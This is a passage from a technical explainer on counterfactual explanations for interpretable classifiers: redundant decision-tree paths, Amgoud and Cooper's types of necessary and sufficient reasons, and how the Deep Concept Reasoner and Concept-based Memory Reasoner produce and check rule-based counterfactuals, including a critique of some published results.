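The path that a decision tree prints can also contain conditions that made no difference. For example, the loan tree approves someone with an income of 80 and a debt of 20 by the path "income above 40, debt above 15, income above 70". The tree approves anyone with an income above 70, and the debt condition appears only because the tree tests debt before it tests whether income exceeds 70. But someone who reads the path as a list of reasons could conclude that owing more than 15 helped the person get the loan.

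*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) calls such a path redundant. To detect redundancy, a program removes a condition and checks every path that leads to a different class. If each of those paths still contradicts at least one remaining condition, the decision did not need the removed condition. In the example, one rejecting path requires an income of at most 40 and the other requires an income of at most 70. Both contradict "income above 70", so the decision does not need the condition about debt.

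This happens even in very small trees. Izza and colleagues trained one on a standard teaching dataset about whether to play tennis, using commercial software that searches for optimal trees. One of its paths predicts play when humidity is high and the outlook is overcast, but an overcast outlook is sufficient at any humidity. Their 2022 paper takes another example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read a message. One path predicts that they will read a short follow-up from a known author, but the tree predicts the same for any short message from a known author. Someone looking for a counterfactual by negating each condition on that path would not find one by changing the follow-up to a new thread.

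The gap between the path and the actual reason can grow without limit. The 2020 paper proves this with a function that groups the features into pairs and outputs 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. A tree for this function can check the pairs one after another. Suppose the first feature in every pair is 1, and the second is 0 in every pair except the last. The tree then tests every feature, so with 20 features the path has 20 conditions, although the two for the last pair are enough to guarantee the output. Pruning would not help, because removing any node would make the tree wrong for some other input.

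In experiments with widely used tree-learning tools, the same researchers found that most paths were redundant for a significant number of datasets. In some trees, redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. The later paper also reports redundant paths in trees optimised for sparsity, and proves that only a very restricted class of functions can have trees without redundant paths.

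Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. The path accurately records the tests that the program ran, and someone auditing the computation may want all of them. But it is a poor guide to what the decision depended on, which is what a counterfactual is about. A program can remove the unneeded conditions from a path in polynomial time, and in the experiments this took negligible time.

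### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper take a more general approach. They start from nine axioms, properties that a method for producing counterfactuals might have, and work out which can hold together. The resulting explanations take two forms. A necessary reason is a part of the input without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason is a condition that would have changed the decision had it held. Within these two forms, they distinguish five types.

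Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach if the day is hot. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema. The table shows explanations for why it sends a climber to the mountains on a mild day. The first row is an exception because the mountains have no global necessary reason.

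| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No input without these values gets this class | Hot (for the beach) |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing these values always changes the decision, if the rest of the input stays the same | Mild |
| Global sufficient | No input with these values gets this class | Freezing and climbing |
| Sceptical sufficient | No input with these values gets this class, and the present input has none of them | Hot |
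| Credulous sufficient | Putting these new values into the present input changes the decision | Freezing |

"Freezing" is only a credulous reason, because it depends on the friend. A climber would go to the cinema on a freezing day, but a skier would go to the mountains. Adding "climbing" removes this dependence and produces a global sufficient reason. The same step turns a counterfactual example into a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, with temperature as the changed feature and climbing as the support.

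Turning the applied rule around amounts to claiming a sceptical necessary reason. "You were rejected because your income is at most 40" becomes "with any other income, you would have been approved", or at least with any income above 40. One of Amgoud and Cooper's impossibility theorems shows that explanations of this type cannot always be available. It concerns three axioms:

- Success: the method always returns at least one explanation.
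- Feasibility: each explanation consists only of values that the input has.
- Sceptical Validity: replacing all the values in the explanation changes the decision, whatever the new values are.

Suppose a friend likes reading, the day is freezing, and the classifier chooses the cinema. By Success and Feasibility, the method has to return the temperature, the activity, both or neither. If it returns the temperature, a mild day is a counterexample, because the classifier still chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If it returns the activity, climbing is a counterexample, because the classifier also chooses the cinema for a climber on a freezing day. If it returns both, a mild day with a friend who likes skiing is a counterexample, because the choice is again the cinema. If it returns neither, nothing changes, so the choice stays the same. Every possible answer violates Sceptical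 Validity, so this one case proves that no method can satisfy all three properties.

The loan applicant is another such case. The tree still rejects them if their income rises from 38 to 39, if their debt rises from 20 to 21, or if both happen. This outcome is likely when features have many possible values, because a set of values is a necessary reason only if every way of replacing them changes the decision. When all the features are yes-or-no, each value has only one alternative, so there is always some set of values whose reversal changes the decision, though it need not be a single condition from the applied rule.

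Amgoud and Cooper prove seven impossibility results of this kind, including the one in the first section about building guaranteed explanations entirely from new values. They also show that the list is complete, meaning that each combination of axioms can be satisfied by some method unless it is excluded by these results or conflicts with simple implications between the axioms.

They find that nearly all existing methods produce credulous sufficient reasons under this scheme. This is true whether a method minimises distance or the number of changed features, so it applies to the exact searches in the previous section as well as to heuristics. A solver can prove that no nearer counterfactual exists, but its answer still concerns one altered input, and changing another feature may undo the new decision.

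This concentration has practical reasons. At least one credulous reason exists for every decision, and checking one takes a single run of the model. To check a sceptical or global sufficient reason, a program has to show that no input containing the proposed values still gets the old class. Amgoud and Cooper show that this problem is co-NP-complete for models written as logical formulas, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

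They nevertheless suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better. A single necessary reason covers every replacement value, while sufficient reasons have to list the replacements one by one. They base this on earlier findings in cognitive science that people prefer short explanations, and did not test the five types on people. They also point out that credulous reasons lose their main advantage when an explanation may include only features a person can change. If only a change in the applicant's age would alter the decision, for example, there is no counterfactual to offer.

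## How the Deep Concept Reasoner turns its own rules into counterfactuals

A decision tree or rule list has the same rules for every input, so a program can search all of them for a route to the desired class. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), a neural network that generates new rules for each input and calculates its prediction from them. To find a counterfactual, a program inverts the concepts in the applied rule one at a time until the prediction changes. This avoids a search through pixels or other raw data. However, a different input can produce different rules, so the rules for one input don't determine the model's prediction for another.

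Barbiero and colleagues designed DCR to avoid a trade-off in models that predict concepts first. A model that passes on only a truth degree for each concept loses information. Two fruits may both be yellow to degree 0.9, although one is slightly green and the other slightly brown. Adding an embedding for each concept preserves more information and often makes the predictions more accurate, but the individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing to people. A decision tree trained on them would still have explicit rules, such as "if the third number for 'yellow' is below −2", but nobody could understand them. DCR uses the embeddings to generate a rule and the truth degrees to evaluate it, so every condition in the rule concerns a named concept.

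### How DCR generates and applies a rule

A concept encoder first gives each concept a truth degree and an embedding. For each class, DCR has two small neural networks that take the embeddings as input. One network sets each concept's role, which is near 1 if the concept should appear in the rule as it is and near 0 if it should appear with a "not". The other sets its relevance, which is near 1 if the rule should use the concept and near 0 if the rule should ignore it.

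The paper illustrates this with a rule for bananas and the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". Bananas can be soft or hard, so the rule is "not round and yellow". For a soft, yellow fruit that is not round, the calculation is:

| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Truth degree of the literal | Relevance | Value used in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
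| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A literal is true when the concept's role and truth degree agree. "Round" has a role of 0, so its literal is "not round", which is true of the fruit. "Soft" also has a role of 0, but "not soft" is false. Because the relevance of "soft" is 0, DCR replaces the literal's value with 1, which has no effect on an "and". All three values are now 1, so the score for "banana" is also 1.

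In a trained model, these numbers can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The experiments use Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If concept *i* has the truth degree *c*, the role *φ* and the relevance *r*, the truth degree of its literal is

$$\ell_i = \min\{\max(1-\varphi_i,\ c_i),\ \max(1-c_i,\ \varphi_i)\}$$

and the score of the class is

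$$\hat{y} = \min_i\ \max(1-r_i,\ \ell_i)$$

The literal gets a high value only if the truth degree and the role are both high or both low. If "yellow" has a truth degree of 0.9 but a role of only 0.7, its literal gets 0.7, so an uncertain role limits the literal's value even when the concept is clearly present.

Since the score is a minimum, the weakest condition determines it. The other conditions can vary without affecting the score as long as they stay above the weakest one.

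### How relevance limits a concept's effect

Suppose "yellow" has a role of 1 and its truth degree drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If its relevance is 0.8, the value used in the rule drops from 0.9 to 0.2. If its relevance is 0.4, the value drops only to 0.6. The value can't go below one minus the relevance, however false the literal becomes. So with a relevance of 0.4, losing the yellow colour alone can't bring the score for "banana" below 0.6.

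If the roles and truth degrees are all close to 0 or 1, inverting a concept lowers the predicted class's score to about one minus the concept's relevance. Inverting the most relevant concept therefore lowers the score the most, which is a good reason to begin a counterfactual search there. Inverting more concepts in the same rule can't lower the score further, because each of them alone would leave it higher. These extra inversions can change the prediction only by raising another class's score.

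The ranking is less reliable when truth degrees are near the middle. Suppose "yellow" has a relevance of 0.9 and a truth degree of 0.6, while "round" has a relevance of 0.7 and a truth degree of 0. Inverting "yellow" lowers its value to 0.4, but inverting "round" lowers the value of "not round" to 0.3, so the less relevant concept has the larger effect.

DCR makes the concepts compete for relevance in order to keep the rules short. For each class, the relevance network gives every concept a raw score *s*. With *k* concepts, the relevance of concept *i* is

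$$r_i = \sigma\Big(\gamma_i - \frac{\tau}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma_j\Big), \qquad \gamma_i = s_i - \log\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and converts 0 into 0.5. The user chooses τ, and a higher value makes more concepts relevant. When τ is 1, the formula compares each raw score with the average. For example, raw scores of 3, 2 and −2 have an average of 1 and give relevances of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.05.

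With two concepts and a τ of 1, the two relevances always add up to 1, so no rule can depend fully on both concepts. Some tasks therefore require a higher τ.

### Inverting concepts until the prediction changes

The procedure for finding a counterfactual has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts in the applied rule by relevance.
2. Invert the truth degree of the most relevant concept, for example from 0.9 to 0.1.
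3. If the prediction stays the same, invert the next concept as well.
4. Stop when the prediction changes, and give the new rule as the counterfactual explanation.

Barbiero and colleagues credit Wachter and colleagues with the idea of starting from the most relevant features, but in the 2017 law-school example, Wachter's group looked for the nearest altered input. DCR's greedy procedure goes through the concepts in a fixed order and never restores one it has inverted, so it doesn't necessarily find the smallest set of changes.

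It may also fail to find any counterfactual, because breaking a rule removes support for one class without providing support for another. Suppose a model has only two classes, "banana" and "cucumber", and predicts the one with the higher score. For a certain banana, it generates these rules:

- Banana: not round (relevance 0.9) and yellow (relevance 0.8).
- Cucumber: not round (relevance 0.95) and not yellow (relevance 0.9).

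The procedure inverts "round" first. This lowers the score for "banana" to 0.1, but the cucumber rule also requires a fruit that isn't round, so the score for "cucumber" is only 0.05 and the model still predicts a banana. The procedure then inverts "yellow" too, which leaves both scores unchanged, and it has no more concepts to invert. Inverting "yellow" alone would have changed the prediction to a cucumber, because the score for "banana" would have dropped to 0.2 and the score for "cucumber" would have risen to about 1.

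In other cases, the concept that would lead to another class is missing from the applied rule. One of the paper's tasks, MNIST-Addition, is to add two handwritten digits. The model has ten concepts for each image, such as "the first digit is 9". Its rule for a sum of 18 is "the first digit is 9 and the second digit is 9". To get a sum of 17, one digit has to become an 8. The procedure can only invert the two concepts in the rule, which leaves an image with no digit. Barbiero and colleagues did not include this dataset in their counterfactual test.

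DCR also generates rules for the classes it doesn't predict. In principle, these could show what each class would require, but they may be poor guides. The training code in the *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial* for PyTorch, Explain!, the software library that includes DCR, compares every class's score with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the input is a banana, the rule for "lemon" therefore only has to be false. "Round and yellow" is false for a banana, but so is "not yellow". Under the second rule, inverting "yellow" would make the banana count as a lemon.

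### How well the rules predict

The paper evaluates DCR on six datasets. Three of them are synthetic, with 3,000 examples each:

- XOR: the input is two numbers between 0 and 1, and the two concepts are whether each is above 0.5. The class is 1 if exactly one of them is.
- Trigonometry: the concepts are whether each of three hidden numbers is positive. The class is 1 if the first two numbers have a positive sum.
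- Vector, which the paper also calls Dot: the concepts are whether each of two arrows points in roughly the same direction as a reference arrow. The class depends on whether the two arrows point in roughly the same direction as each other.

The other datasets are MNIST-Addition, CelebA (photographs of celebrities with labels such as "beard") and Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules labeled by whether they cause genetic mutations. Mutagenicity has no ready-made concepts, so the researchers trained a separate network on the molecules, grouped its internal representations into 30 clusters, and treated each cluster as a concept. People have to work out what a cluster means by looking at example molecules. Some clusters are easy to interpret, such as one that highlights carbon atoms. Two others highlight a star-shaped structure that occurs in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules.

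DCR was often more accurate than interpretable models that received only truth degrees, such as decision trees and logistic regression. Its advantage reached about 25% on a standard measure of how well a model separates classes. The gains were largest on Vector and CelebA, where the truth degrees were designed to omit information that the embeddings contain. On CelebA, the researchers trained each model on three facial attributes and tested it on a partly different set. The interpretable models did little better than chance, while DCR could still use the related information in the embeddings.

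On MNIST-Addition, DCR predicted 97.4% of the sums correctly. Four systems that already had the rules of addition scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. DCR learned its rules from the sums alone, without labels for the individual digits. The researchers then matched its unnamed concepts to digits and found that all but one of the rules for 10,000 training examples were correct. The incorrect rule gave 8 as the sum of 3 and 6 and applied to only one example.

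This result required an addition to the model. Because the digits had no labels, the network could have encoded their identity in the finer details of its outputs instead of learning clear concepts. Barbiero and colleagues therefore made the network assign one digit to each image and trained a second classifier that received only these assignments.

The printed rules round the fuzzy values to true or false. In the examples the paper lists for XOR, Trigonometry and MNIST-Addition, the rounded rule gave a different class from the fuzzy rule in at most 0.02% of cases. A reader of the printed rule therefore loses very little by not seeing the exact values, at least for the original input.

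### Testing the counterfactuals

The counterfactual test covers XOR, Trigonometry, Vector and Mutagenicity. The researchers inverted concepts in order of relevance and recorded the model's confidence in its prediction after each inversion. If confidence drops quickly, the area under the resulting curve is small and a counterfactual should be easier to find.

They compared DCR with decision trees, logistic regression, XGBoost, LIME and ReLU Net. LIME explains individual predictions with a surrogate, here for XGBoost, and ReLU Net is a neural network that also provides explanations of individual predictions. The average areas were:

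| Method | XOR | Trigonometry | Vector | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |
| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.992 | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| ReLU Net | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.279 |
| LIME | 0.674 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.249 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.924 |

Barbiero and colleagues state that DCR had the lowest area on three of the four datasets, but their figures show this for only two, Trigonometry and Vector. On XOR, the decision tree's area was lower by 0.005, which is effectively a tie. On Mutagenicity, DCR's area was almost four times the decision tree's, and only XGBoost's was higher. Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's confidence on that dataset as "a bit higher" than that of the interpretable models.

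Even DCR's two wins are uncertain. The paper gives a spread for each average, and DCR's spreads range from 0.436 to 0.505. DCR leads the decision tree by 0.049 on Vector and 0.140 on Trigonometry, and even the larger lead is less than a third of DCR's spread.

The very high figure for logistic regression on XOR also shows that the area depends on the model as well as the ranking of concepts. Logistic regression adds up a separate effect for each concept, so it can't represent "exactly one of the two", and no ranking could make up for this.

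The comparison included no gradient-based method for finding counterfactuals and no exact search of the kind available for decision trees. It therefore can't show that DCR's counterfactuals are closer to the original input, or quicker to compute, than those from a dedicated search. A drop in confidence also doesn't guarantee a change of class, as the banana and cucumber rules illustrate.

### When every concept is relevant

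The test depends on ranking concepts by relevance, but the published settings appear to make all the relevances almost equal. Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 100 for CelebA and for all the datasets in the counterfactual test. Every γ in the relevance formula is negative, and their average is at most −log *k*, where *k* is the number of concepts. The number inside σ is therefore at least (100 − *k*) log *k*, which is about 68 for two concepts, 107 for three and 238 for 30. Each relevance is then within 10⁻²⁹ of 1, and a computer's usual number formats round it to exactly 1. This leaves all the concepts tied, so a program that sorts them by relevance has to order them arbitrarily.

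The average rule lengths in the paper agree with this calculation for the synthetic datasets, where the rules contain both concepts in XOR and Vector and all three in Trigonometry. They don't agree for Mutagenicity, where the average rule has 13.57 of the 30 concepts, or for CelebA, where it has exactly one of the three. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the calculation may not describe how the model ran on those two datasets.

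When every concept is fully relevant, the applied rule can only repeat the input's own concepts. The score is high only if all the literals are true, so present concepts must appear as they are and absent ones with a "not". The rules the paper prints for individual inputs in Trigonometry follow this pattern. For example, an input with only the second and third concepts gets the rule "not the first, and the second, and the third".

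A rule like this doesn't show which concepts matter. In Trigonometry, the correct class depends only on the sum of the first two hidden numbers, yet the third concept still appears in the rules, including those the paper lists as correct. Unlike a decision tree, DCR has no fixed set of paths that a program could check for such redundant conditions.

The results for Mutagenicity are also hard to explain. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the slow drop in confidence to rules that give equal relevance to many concepts. But a rule's score is the minimum over its concepts' scores, so the number of relevant concepts makes no difference by itself. If the rule stays fixed and the relevances are all close to 1, inverting one concept that is clearly present or absent should bring the score close to 0. Confidence can stay high if the relevances are much lower, such as 0.4, or if the networks generate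 a new rule after the inversion.

### The published counterfactual examples

The paper lists seven counterfactuals. Here, 1 means that a concept is present and 0 that it is absent:

| Dataset | Concepts before | Class before | Concepts after | Class after | Concepts inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| XOR | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Trigonometry | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
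| Trigonometry | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Vector | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Vector | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| CelebA | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 of 3 |

Barbiero and colleagues aim for counterfactuals as close as possible to the original input. Five of these examples invert more than one concept, and three invert every concept, the largest change the concepts allow.

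In the Vector examples, one inversion might have been enough to change the class. The first example starts from concepts 1, 0 and class 0, and the second starts from concepts 0, 0 and class 1. The two inputs differ only in their first concept. If the class depended only on the concepts, inverting the first concept would have changed the class in both cases. The paper doesn't discuss this, so any explanation is an inference from the table.

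The greedy order could be responsible. Suppose the procedure inverted the second concept first. In the first example, the concepts would go from 1, 0 to 1, 1, which the second example shows can also have class 0, so the procedure would then invert the first concept too and reach 0, 1, with class 1. The same order would produce the second example. With all the relevances tied, the procedure could easily have started with the wrong concept.

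But this explanation assumes that the class depends only on the first concept. A model like that would do no better than chance on Vector, because one arrow's direction doesn't help predict whether a second, randomly chosen arrow points the same way. Even both concepts together don't determine the class, since two arrows can each be within 90 degrees of a reference arrow and still point in nearly opposite directions. DCR does better than the models that use only truth degrees, so it must sometimes assign different classes to inputs with the same concepts, using the extra information in the embeddings.

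The embeddings could also explain the two inversions. Suppose that for the first input, DCR generates the rule "the first concept and not the second" for class 0, and "the second concept and not the first" for class 1. Inverting either concept makes the class 0 rule false without making the class 1 rule true, so both scores are close to 0 and class 0 may remain slightly ahead. Inverting the other concept as well makes the class 1 rule true. In this case the procedure needs both inversions, in either order, even though an input that differs in only one concept has a different class.

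The second explanation is more likely for Vector, because the predictions there have to depend on the embeddings. Two examples can't rule out that the order also played a part.

DCR depends on embeddings in the same way on XOR, even though the two concepts fully determine the correct class. Both concepts appear in every rule, and the role network processes their embeddings separately. The rule for class 0 has to be true when both concepts are absent and when both are present. If each embedding contained information only about its own concept, each literal would therefore have to be true whether its concept was present or absent. DCR would then give class 0 a high score even when exactly one concept is present. It can get XOR right only if at least one concept's embedding contains information about more than that concept, which is a form of leakage.

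The CelebA example raises a different problem because it inverts three concepts. The procedure is supposed to invert only concepts in the rule, and the CelebA rules contain exactly one concept on average, so it should have stopped after one inversion. Either the search continued with concepts outside the rule, or the rule changed along the way.

### Whether the rule changes with the concepts

The paper calls the result of each inversion a "new rule", but doesn't specify whether DCR generates another rule or only inverts some of the old rule's literals.

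The PyTorch, Explain! library allows both methods because the part of the model that generates and applies rules takes the embeddings and the truth degrees as separate inputs. The role and relevance networks use only the embeddings, so the rule stays the same if a program inverts a truth degree and leaves the embeddings alone. If the program also supplies new embeddings, the networks can generate a different rule. The library's *User Guide* lists no functions for counterfactuals, so the documentation doesn't show which method the experiments used.

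The two methods answer different questions. Suppose the model classifies a ripe banana by the rule "not round and yellow". With the rule fixed, inverting "yellow" lowers the score for "banana", and the explanation would be "if the fruit had not been yellow, the model would not have classified it as a banana". But given a photograph of an unripe banana, the encoder produces new embeddings, and the networks might then generate the rule "not round and not yellow" and still predict "banana". The explanation would be correct about the old rule but wrong about the model's behaviour on real fruit that isn't yellow.

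The program computes the original prediction from the rule, so a fixed rule can still support the claim that the score would have dropped if the truth degree for "yellow" had been low and everything else inside the model, including the embedding for "yellow", had stayed the same. That combination may never occur with a real input, since the same encoder produces both the truth degree and the embedding.

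Barbiero and colleagues tested how stable the explanations are when the input changes slightly. On the XOR, Trigonometry and Mutagenicity datasets, DCR's explanations didn't change measurably. On Vector, their average sensitivity was 0.165, compared with 0.592 for LIME and 0.148 for ReLU Net. But the test used only small changes that left the prediction the same. A counterfactual has to change the prediction, so a rule could be stable throughout the test and still change when the class does.

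DCR explains only part of how a model uses concept embeddings to make a prediction, although the library's tutorial presents it as the answer to that question. The rule shows how the truth degrees produce the score, but it doesn't explain how two neural networks determine the roles and relevances.

### Combining the rules into a global explanation

Collecting the rules that DCR has already generated is one way to find out what other inputs would produce. For each class, Barbiero and colleagues round the rules for all the training examples and join them with "or". For a sum of 17 in MNIST-Addition, the result is "9 and 8, or 8 and 9". The library also counts how many examples each rule covers.

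Such a list could help with the problem of the missing class. For two nines, a program could compare the applied rule with the rules listed for 17 and find that changing either digit to 8 would satisfy one of those rules. It would then change both "the first digit is 9" and "the first digit is 8" at once, which the original procedure can't do.

However, DCR doesn't use this list when it makes a prediction. It generated each rule on the list for a particular training example, and a new input's embeddings may produce different rules. The input may therefore satisfy a listed rule for one class and still get another class. In Vector, the same rule can even appear on the lists for both classes, because every rule contains both concepts and inputs with the same concepts can have different classes.

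Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that global rules "may not perfectly align with the exact reasoning of the model", which could be a problem for users who need to understand its overall behaviour precisely. A counterfactual from the combined rules is therefore a candidate that a program still has to check by running the model on a suitable input.

They also note that DCR's rules can become much longer when separating two classes takes many concepts, although they consider this rare in practice. In Mutagenicity, the rules of a decision tree trained on truth degrees averaged 4.84 concepts, and DCR's were almost three times as long. They add that DCR requires either data with labelled concepts or a good method for discovering them. Without clear concepts, a counterfactual might be "if cluster 11 had been absent", which is of little use to someone who doesn't know what cluster 11 represents.

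## Fixed rule memories and learned counterfactual generators

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) generates a new rule for each input, so nobody can list its rules in advance. Some of the same researchers later built two models that take different approaches. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) chooses from a fixed list of rules, which people can check before they use the model. Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models (CF-CBMs) include a neural network that learns to propose counterfactuals, and they have no rules.

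### Choosing a rule instead of generating one

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, describe how CMR learns a small memory of rules for each class, with room for 3 to 20 rules in most of their experiments. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. The rules stay fixed after training, and CMR classifies an input in three steps:

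1. The concept encoder determines which concepts are present.
2. Another neural network, the selector, divides a total weight of 1 among the rules.
3. The program evaluates the rules on the concepts and adds up the weights of the true ones.

The score of the class is therefore

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j w_j(x)\,\ell_j(c)$$

where *w* is the weight the selector gives to rule *j* for the input *x*, and *ℓ* is 1 if the rule is true of the concepts *c* and 0 if it is false. If one rule gets almost all the weight, the prediction is simply whether that rule is true.

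DCR's networks can combine the concepts into any rule, while CMR's selector can use only the rules in its memory. Some later models still generate their rules, such as the text model described in *CLMN* (2025), which uses networks much like DCR's.

### What the memory can guarantee

Suppose CMR decides whether a banana is ripe from the concepts "yellow", "green" and "soft", and has learned two rules for "ripe":

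1. Yellow and not green.
2. Soft and not green.

For a banana that is yellow and soft, a program can work out the effect of each change from the memory:

| Change | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Still ripe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | Yes |
| Not yellow | False | True | Depends on the selector |
| Not soft | True | False | Depends on the selector |
| Also green | False | False | No |
| Neither yellow nor soft | False | False | No |

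When every rule is false, the score is 0 no matter how the selector divides the weight. The memory therefore guarantees that CMR never labels a banana ripe if the encoder classifies it as green. In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, "green" is a global sufficient reason.

It is harder to guarantee that an altered input will gain a class than that it will lose one. To gain a class, the input must satisfy at least one of the class's rules, so the memory can rule out changes that satisfy none of them. But unless the input satisfies all the rules, the selector may still give most of the weight to one it doesn't satisfy.

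When an input is outside the class, the rule the selector chose for it is also a poor guide to what would bring it into the class. Training rewards CMR for choosing rules that resemble the input's concepts, but only for inputs in the class. For other inputs, any rule that evaluates to false gives the right answer, even one that has little in common with the input.

### Checking the rules before deployment

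To check a property in advance, Debot and colleagues turn the memory into a logical formula in which the selector may choose any one rule. A program then tries every combination of concepts with every choice of rule. If the property holds in every case, it holds whichever rule the selector chooses.

Debot and colleagues tested this on two datasets. On MNIST-Addition, they verified that CMR can't predict a sum from concepts that place two different digits in the same image. On CelebA, they used a version with 12 concepts and verified that CMR never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. One rule for wavy hair does include "bald", but it requires all 12 concepts, including blond hair, so they dismissed it as impossible to satisfy. But the encoder predicts each concept separately, so nothing in the model prevents it from predicting both bald and blond for the same face. The guarantee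 therefore depends on the encoder never predicting all 12 concepts at once, although a face with all 12 would be very unusual.

Two of the three rules for "male" in the same rulebook include "not bald", which the paper doesn't mention. The third requires all 12 concepts. On the same assumption, CMR can never classify a bald person as male. The counterfactual "If he had not been bald, the model could have classified him as male" is therefore accurate about the model, though it sounds absurd. A tester could find this error by reading the three rules, without running the model on any photographs.

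For other datasets, the memory guarantees much less. In CEBaB, the task is to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative using concepts such as "food is good". For both classes, CMR learned a rule with no conditions, which is always true, and at least one rule that requires the food to be both good and bad, which is always false. The selector can therefore produce either classification for any consistent set of concepts, so the memory alone is not enough to answer any counterfactual question about these reviews.

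Even when every rule in the memory is sensible, the selector can still make the prediction depend on something the rules leave out. Debot and colleagues also trained CMR to classify red and green digits as even or odd, and the learned rules, correctly, did not use colour. These rules guarantee that CMR won't classify a 3 as even in either colour, but changing the colour of a 4 could still change its classification from even to odd, because the selector responds to the image and could choose the rule for 2, which is false for a 4. Debot and colleagues suggest that people could edit the rules to remove biases and ensure that a sensitive concept makes no difference to the decision. Deleting the concept from every rule wouldn't be enough, since the selector could still detect it in the input.

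When a concept is missing, the prediction can depend on the selector. One test of CMR removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, so images of 0 and 3 had the same concepts as images of 1 and 3: a 3 and an unrecognised digit. CMR learned a rule for this combination under both sums, 3 and 4, and relied on the selector to tell them apart. The predicted sum can therefore change from one to the other without any change in the concepts.

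When all the digit concepts were available, the researchers gave the selector the predicted concepts instead of the image. In this version, the concepts alone determine the class, so a program can answer any counterfactual question about them by rerunning the selector on the altered concepts.

### How much the selector contributes to accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with DCR, a decision tree trained on the concepts, and a black-box network without concepts. These are the averages over three runs:

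| Dataset | Decision tree | DCR | CMR | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 96.7 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| MNIST-Addition without 0 and 1 | 77.6 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Coloured digits | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| CelebA | 49.6 | 35.7 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| CUB (bird species) | 51.8 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| CEBaB | 83.2 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The figures are accuracy percentages, except for CUB, where they measure how well the model separates the classes and 50 is chance. CMR did better than DCR on all six tasks and stayed within about four points of the black box. The researchers chose DCR's settings for this comparison and rounded every concept to present or absent. DCR did better on the digit sums in its own paper, which used a different set-up.

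Part of CMR's accuracy comes from information that its rules don't contain. In one experiment, the researchers filled the memory with a decision tree's rules and prevented CMR from learning any others. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, and they attribute the difference to the selector.

Debot and colleagues also prove that CMR can match any neural network classifier, whatever the concepts. The proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. At least one of the last two is always false, so the selector can produce either answer for any input. CMR learned similar rules for CelebA when it had only one concept, "5 o'clock shadow" (stubble). Its rules for black hair were "always", "if there is a shadow" and "if there is no shadow". Debot and colleagues acknowledge that such rules aren't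 meaningful. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rules explain the predictions.

### Rules for the concepts themselves

In CMR, changing one concept does not change the others. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extends the design so that concepts can depend on each other. Its model, H-CMR, learns a graph without loops in which some concepts are parents of others. A neural network predicts the concepts that have no parents. For every other concept, a selector chooses a rule from memory, and the model evaluates the rule on that concept's parents.

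One rule learned from bird photographs predicts a black throat if the throat is not yellow. If a program changes "yellow throat" from present to absent, this rule becomes true, but the selector also receives the new value and may choose a different rule for "black throat". Any change to "black throat" then affects the concepts below it in the graph in the same two ways.

H-CMR also partly solves a problem with DCR's counterfactuals, which can combine a concept's new truth degree with its old embedding. For each concept, H-CMR computes one embedding for when it is present and another for when it is absent, and the selector uses the one that matches the current value. However, both embeddings come from the original image.

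Changes pass only from parents to children, so setting the black throat to absent would not bring back the yellow one. Debot and colleagues stress that the graph shows how the model predicts concepts, not what causes what in the world. In a dataset of everyday photographs, for example, H-CMR learned to predict hooves from a long neck.

The H-CMR paper tests how changes spread by replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones. This improved concept accuracy far more than it did in a network that predicts each concept separately. The result is encouraging, but these corrections bring the concepts closer to the actual image, whereas a counterfactual moves them away from it. The paper also explains how to verify H-CMR's rules in advance but reports no experiment on this.

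### Training a network to propose counterfactuals

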